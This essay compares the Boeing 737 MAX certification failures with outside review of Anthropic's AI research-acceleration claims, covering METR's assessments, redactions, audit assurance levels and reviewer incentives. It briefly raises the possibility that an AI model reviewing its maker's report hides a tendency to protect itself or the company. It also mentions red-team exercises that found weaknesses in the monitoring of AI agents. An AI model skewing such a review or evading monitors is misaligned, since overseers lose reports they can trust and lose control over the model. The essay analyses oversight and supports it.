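The FAA limits how often a failure may occur according to how severe its effects would be. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one up to once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one up to once in a billion. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The FAA also bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but that ban does not cover major failures, so MCAS could rely on one sensor at a time.

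This classification depended on Boeing's assumption, which was consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in 100 does not recover, the airplane crashes once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophes. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to recover. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a crash.

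Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee criticised Boeing for not sharing this with the FAA. The US National Transportation Safety Board had reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The crews in both accidents faced several false alarms at once.

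Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The early version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. The final version also worked at low speed and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if pilots needed simulator sessions.

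In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Separate groups had received fragments of information about it, so each reviewer could approve part of the system without seeing how dangerous it was overall.

Even after the first crash, the bound was not immediately corrected. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came in March 2019.

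### How much Boeing approved itself

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX (91%) to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. After the crashes, many people repeated a different figure, that Boeing had certified 96% of its own work. That figure comes from an FAA official cited by the *New York Times* in 2019, and it describes Boeing's certification work in general in 2018, after the FAA had approved the MAX in 2017.

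The popular claim is therefore roughly right about the scale of delegation, but its figure was not measured on the MAX programme. Neither percentage is a good guide to safety, because one plan can matter more than dozens of others. The Joint Authorities panel criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS, and having too limited a part in the work, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed tests were adequate. The panel did not regard extensive delegation as unsafe in itself.

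Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It may not delegate safety findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The law also protects whistleblowers and penalises supervisors who interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

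The law kept delegation but made the regulator responsible for checking the kind of assumption that had failed. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members but had not eliminated them. Boeing still pays those members, although the law has reduced the pressure on them.

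### Anthropic's research-acceleration claim

Boeing had to meet a hazard scale that the FAA had written, whereas Anthropic wrote its own threshold for research acceleration, chose how to measure progress towards it, and judged the result. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which then produces more capable AI.

*Autonomy Threat Models* quotes the threshold from version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, updated the threshold. A forum post titled *AI hallucinating misleading information* gives the definition as "a doubling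 over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

The public version of the August report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consulting firm's website. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

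A central estimate just below a threshold is not a worst-case bound. Anthropic could correctly say that the factor was probably below two even if it believed there was a 40% chance that the factor was above two. To claim with 95% confidence that its models had not reached the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a range whose upper end was below two. Readers could not tell from the public wording which of these claims Anthropic was making.

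METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought these models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning. As Brinsa recounts, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

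An earlier review found a different weakness. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen additional non-public material. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been low. It expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

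### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's second report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing by then. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to training data, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It conducted about 15 interviews.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

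The interval understates the full uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in the models' scores and not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A company that preferred a low number could therefore have reported 1.1 and defended it, even though a critic could have reported 2.9 from the same data.

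METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the figure may be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

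Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An outsider with access only to released models would have underestimated the current rate.

The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. It was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, but other changes, such as hiring, probably mattered in late 2025. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time one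 used to take may still have to wait for computers to run them.

A further difficulty is that the threshold compares today's progress with progress before AI helped at all, while METR's baseline includes a period when AI already helped a little. If the measured acceleration is a, AI's share of it is s, and AI had already multiplied the baseline rate by b, then AI has multiplied the original rate by

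b × [1 + s(a − 1)]

The table uses METR's 80% for s and its estimate and interval for a. The two values of b are illustrative.

| Measured acceleration | AI made no difference to the baseline (b = 1) | AI had made the baseline 20% faster (b = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower end) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 (estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 (upper end) | 2.4 | 2.9 |

With the central estimate, Anthropic could be above or below a doubling, depending on how much AI helped before October 2025, which the benchmark trend cannot show. At the upper end, it is above a doubling in both columns. These figures describe October, so they do not prove that Anthropic's claim about its July models was false, but they do mean that by October the evidence could not rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work. thezvi quotes her as saying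 that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it.

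Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, answered the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would have increased the risk that METR was worried about. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

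The safety argument for secrecy has some merit. If a training method doubles the pace of progress, describing it in public could double the pace elsewhere. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and ETV Bharat reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Anthropic could show the full report to a regulator, or to a second reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing anything to its competitors. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

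He also reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so seeing it might not settle the question.

The redactions gave Anthropic control over what METR could reveal, but METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that the August report had, overall, understated the acceleration. Because Anthropic could have made this criticism harder to publish, outsiders have more reason to believe it than they would a favourable finding published under the same terms.

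### Checks inside the company

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review part of the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. In a 24-minute review, Claude noted the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. Anthropic also published the review's three criticisms, one of which was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record".

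This kind of review is inexpensive, and a model can search more internal documents than a visitor could read. It is useful for finding omissions but adds little independent assurance, because the company trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions. If the model had a hidden tendency to protect itself or its maker, that flaw could affect both the behaviour being assessed and the assessment.

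Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, and it can change the policy at any time, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

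### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

The terms of a review determine how much an outside reviewer can find and report. METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026, and the table compares three of them.

| Review | What METR could see | Control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning | Developers could withhold information | Unless noted in the report, nothing important to the conclusions was missing |
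| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October | Only the internal version of the report | Anthropic could remove any part or block publication | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Most of the best evidence removed |

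METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first of these, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the second. The October review had the harshest terms on paper, but Anthropic removed nothing. The November assessment had much better access, but most of its evidence was redacted. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a company has little to remove when the reviewer has seen little of value.

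A right to block publication matters even if nobody uses it, because reviewers who know the company can stop their report may soften it in advance. Readers also cannot tell how many reviews were never published. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced a programme for independent evaluators with more access.

The November assessment still had limits. Anthropic refused a small number of data requests, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and most information came through a few people. METR called this "relatively narrow". It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's benchmark scores. After a 2025 review, METR had acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the process.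 In its gpt-oss review for OpenAI, METR had also been unable to see how close the scores were to the danger threshold.

Some reviews test a claim directly. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These results depend much less on the developer's honesty than the findings of an interview do, because an attack either gets past the monitor or fails.

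METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. It relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts free model access and computing credits from developers. It depends on these companies less than Boeing's employees depended on Boeing, but it still needs their consent for its next review, and an evaluator that loses access for being too critical can no longer do this work.

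Embedded assessors could rely less on documents the developer selects. In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this programme. An assessor who attends meetings and can speak to any engineer may hear about a worrying result before anyone decides whether to put it in a report. That would have helped at Boeing, where people inside the company knew about the slow simulator response for years.

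An assessor embedded in a company for months may also come to share its assumptions and deadlines. The arrangement is safer if the assessor's own organisation pays the salary and decides on promotion, if any employee can be interviewed without a manager present, and if the company cannot end the contract early because it dislikes a finding.

### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from having a company's report read to having its computers searched. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these degrees of scrutiny.

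- AAL-1 is the best of current practice at the time of their paper, in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
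- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. They consider it technically and organisationally infeasible for now.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect the result. This is also infeasible at present.

METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, particularly access to internal data. But it examined only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. By this account, no existing audit can rule out serious deception. Assessors should account for that possibility when stating their confidence, as they would for the chance of a mistake in the argument.

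To address auditors' incentives, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient reviewer. Auditors should choose their own measures of safety. Companies should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive the unredacted report. An audit should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

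Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. This proposal is partly a constraint on their own field, which makes it more credible.

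### Whether access is evidence

A company can give a reviewer access and still have an unsafe product. Access is valuable only to the extent that it raises the chance of finding an error. Suppose a safety claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and reviewers never object to a correct claim. A reviewer who reads only the company's report might find an existing error one time in five. If that reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to about 17%. A reviewer with data, interviews and the freedom to run tests might find the error four times in five. If that reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%.

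Shopping for reviewers undoes much of this. Suppose the company privately hires three of the better reviewers, whose chances of finding the error are independent, and publishes one favourable report. The chance that at least one of the three misses an existing error is 49%, so the published report leaves an 11% chance that the claim is wrong. Readers who do not know about the other two reviewers would still put that chance at 5%. A public register of all reviews, started before any results are known, would solve this problem.

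Access also helps little if the company controls what the reviewer sees and the error is in the missing material. A reviewer can test for this by requesting a random sample of records and asking several employees the same question separately. For a capability claim, it is better still for the reviewer to run the model. If the company refuses any of these requests, the reviewer should report the refusal as a limit on the conclusion.

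Even strong evidence is weaker for the public when only the reviewer can see it, because the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. METR acknowledged that its readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A reviewer can earn some of this trust by making predictions that outsiders can check later. For example, if Anthropic releases the models behind METR's estimate of research acceleration, others can test them. Outsiders would have no similar way to check a claim that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so they would need more evidence about the review itself.

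### Voluntary audits and legal duties

The American government had mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

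An external auditor is an improvement on an internal review, but calling an auditor external doesn't settle the questions above about access, payment and publication. A manufacturer that conceals safety-critical information can face penalties under the 2020 aviation law, whereas a signatory that withholds the same kind of information from its auditor would break a promise. To give companies stronger reasons to cooperate before a general law exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could make cover for AI risks depend on audits. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, so that a company cannot use a lawsuit to keep an unwelcome result private.
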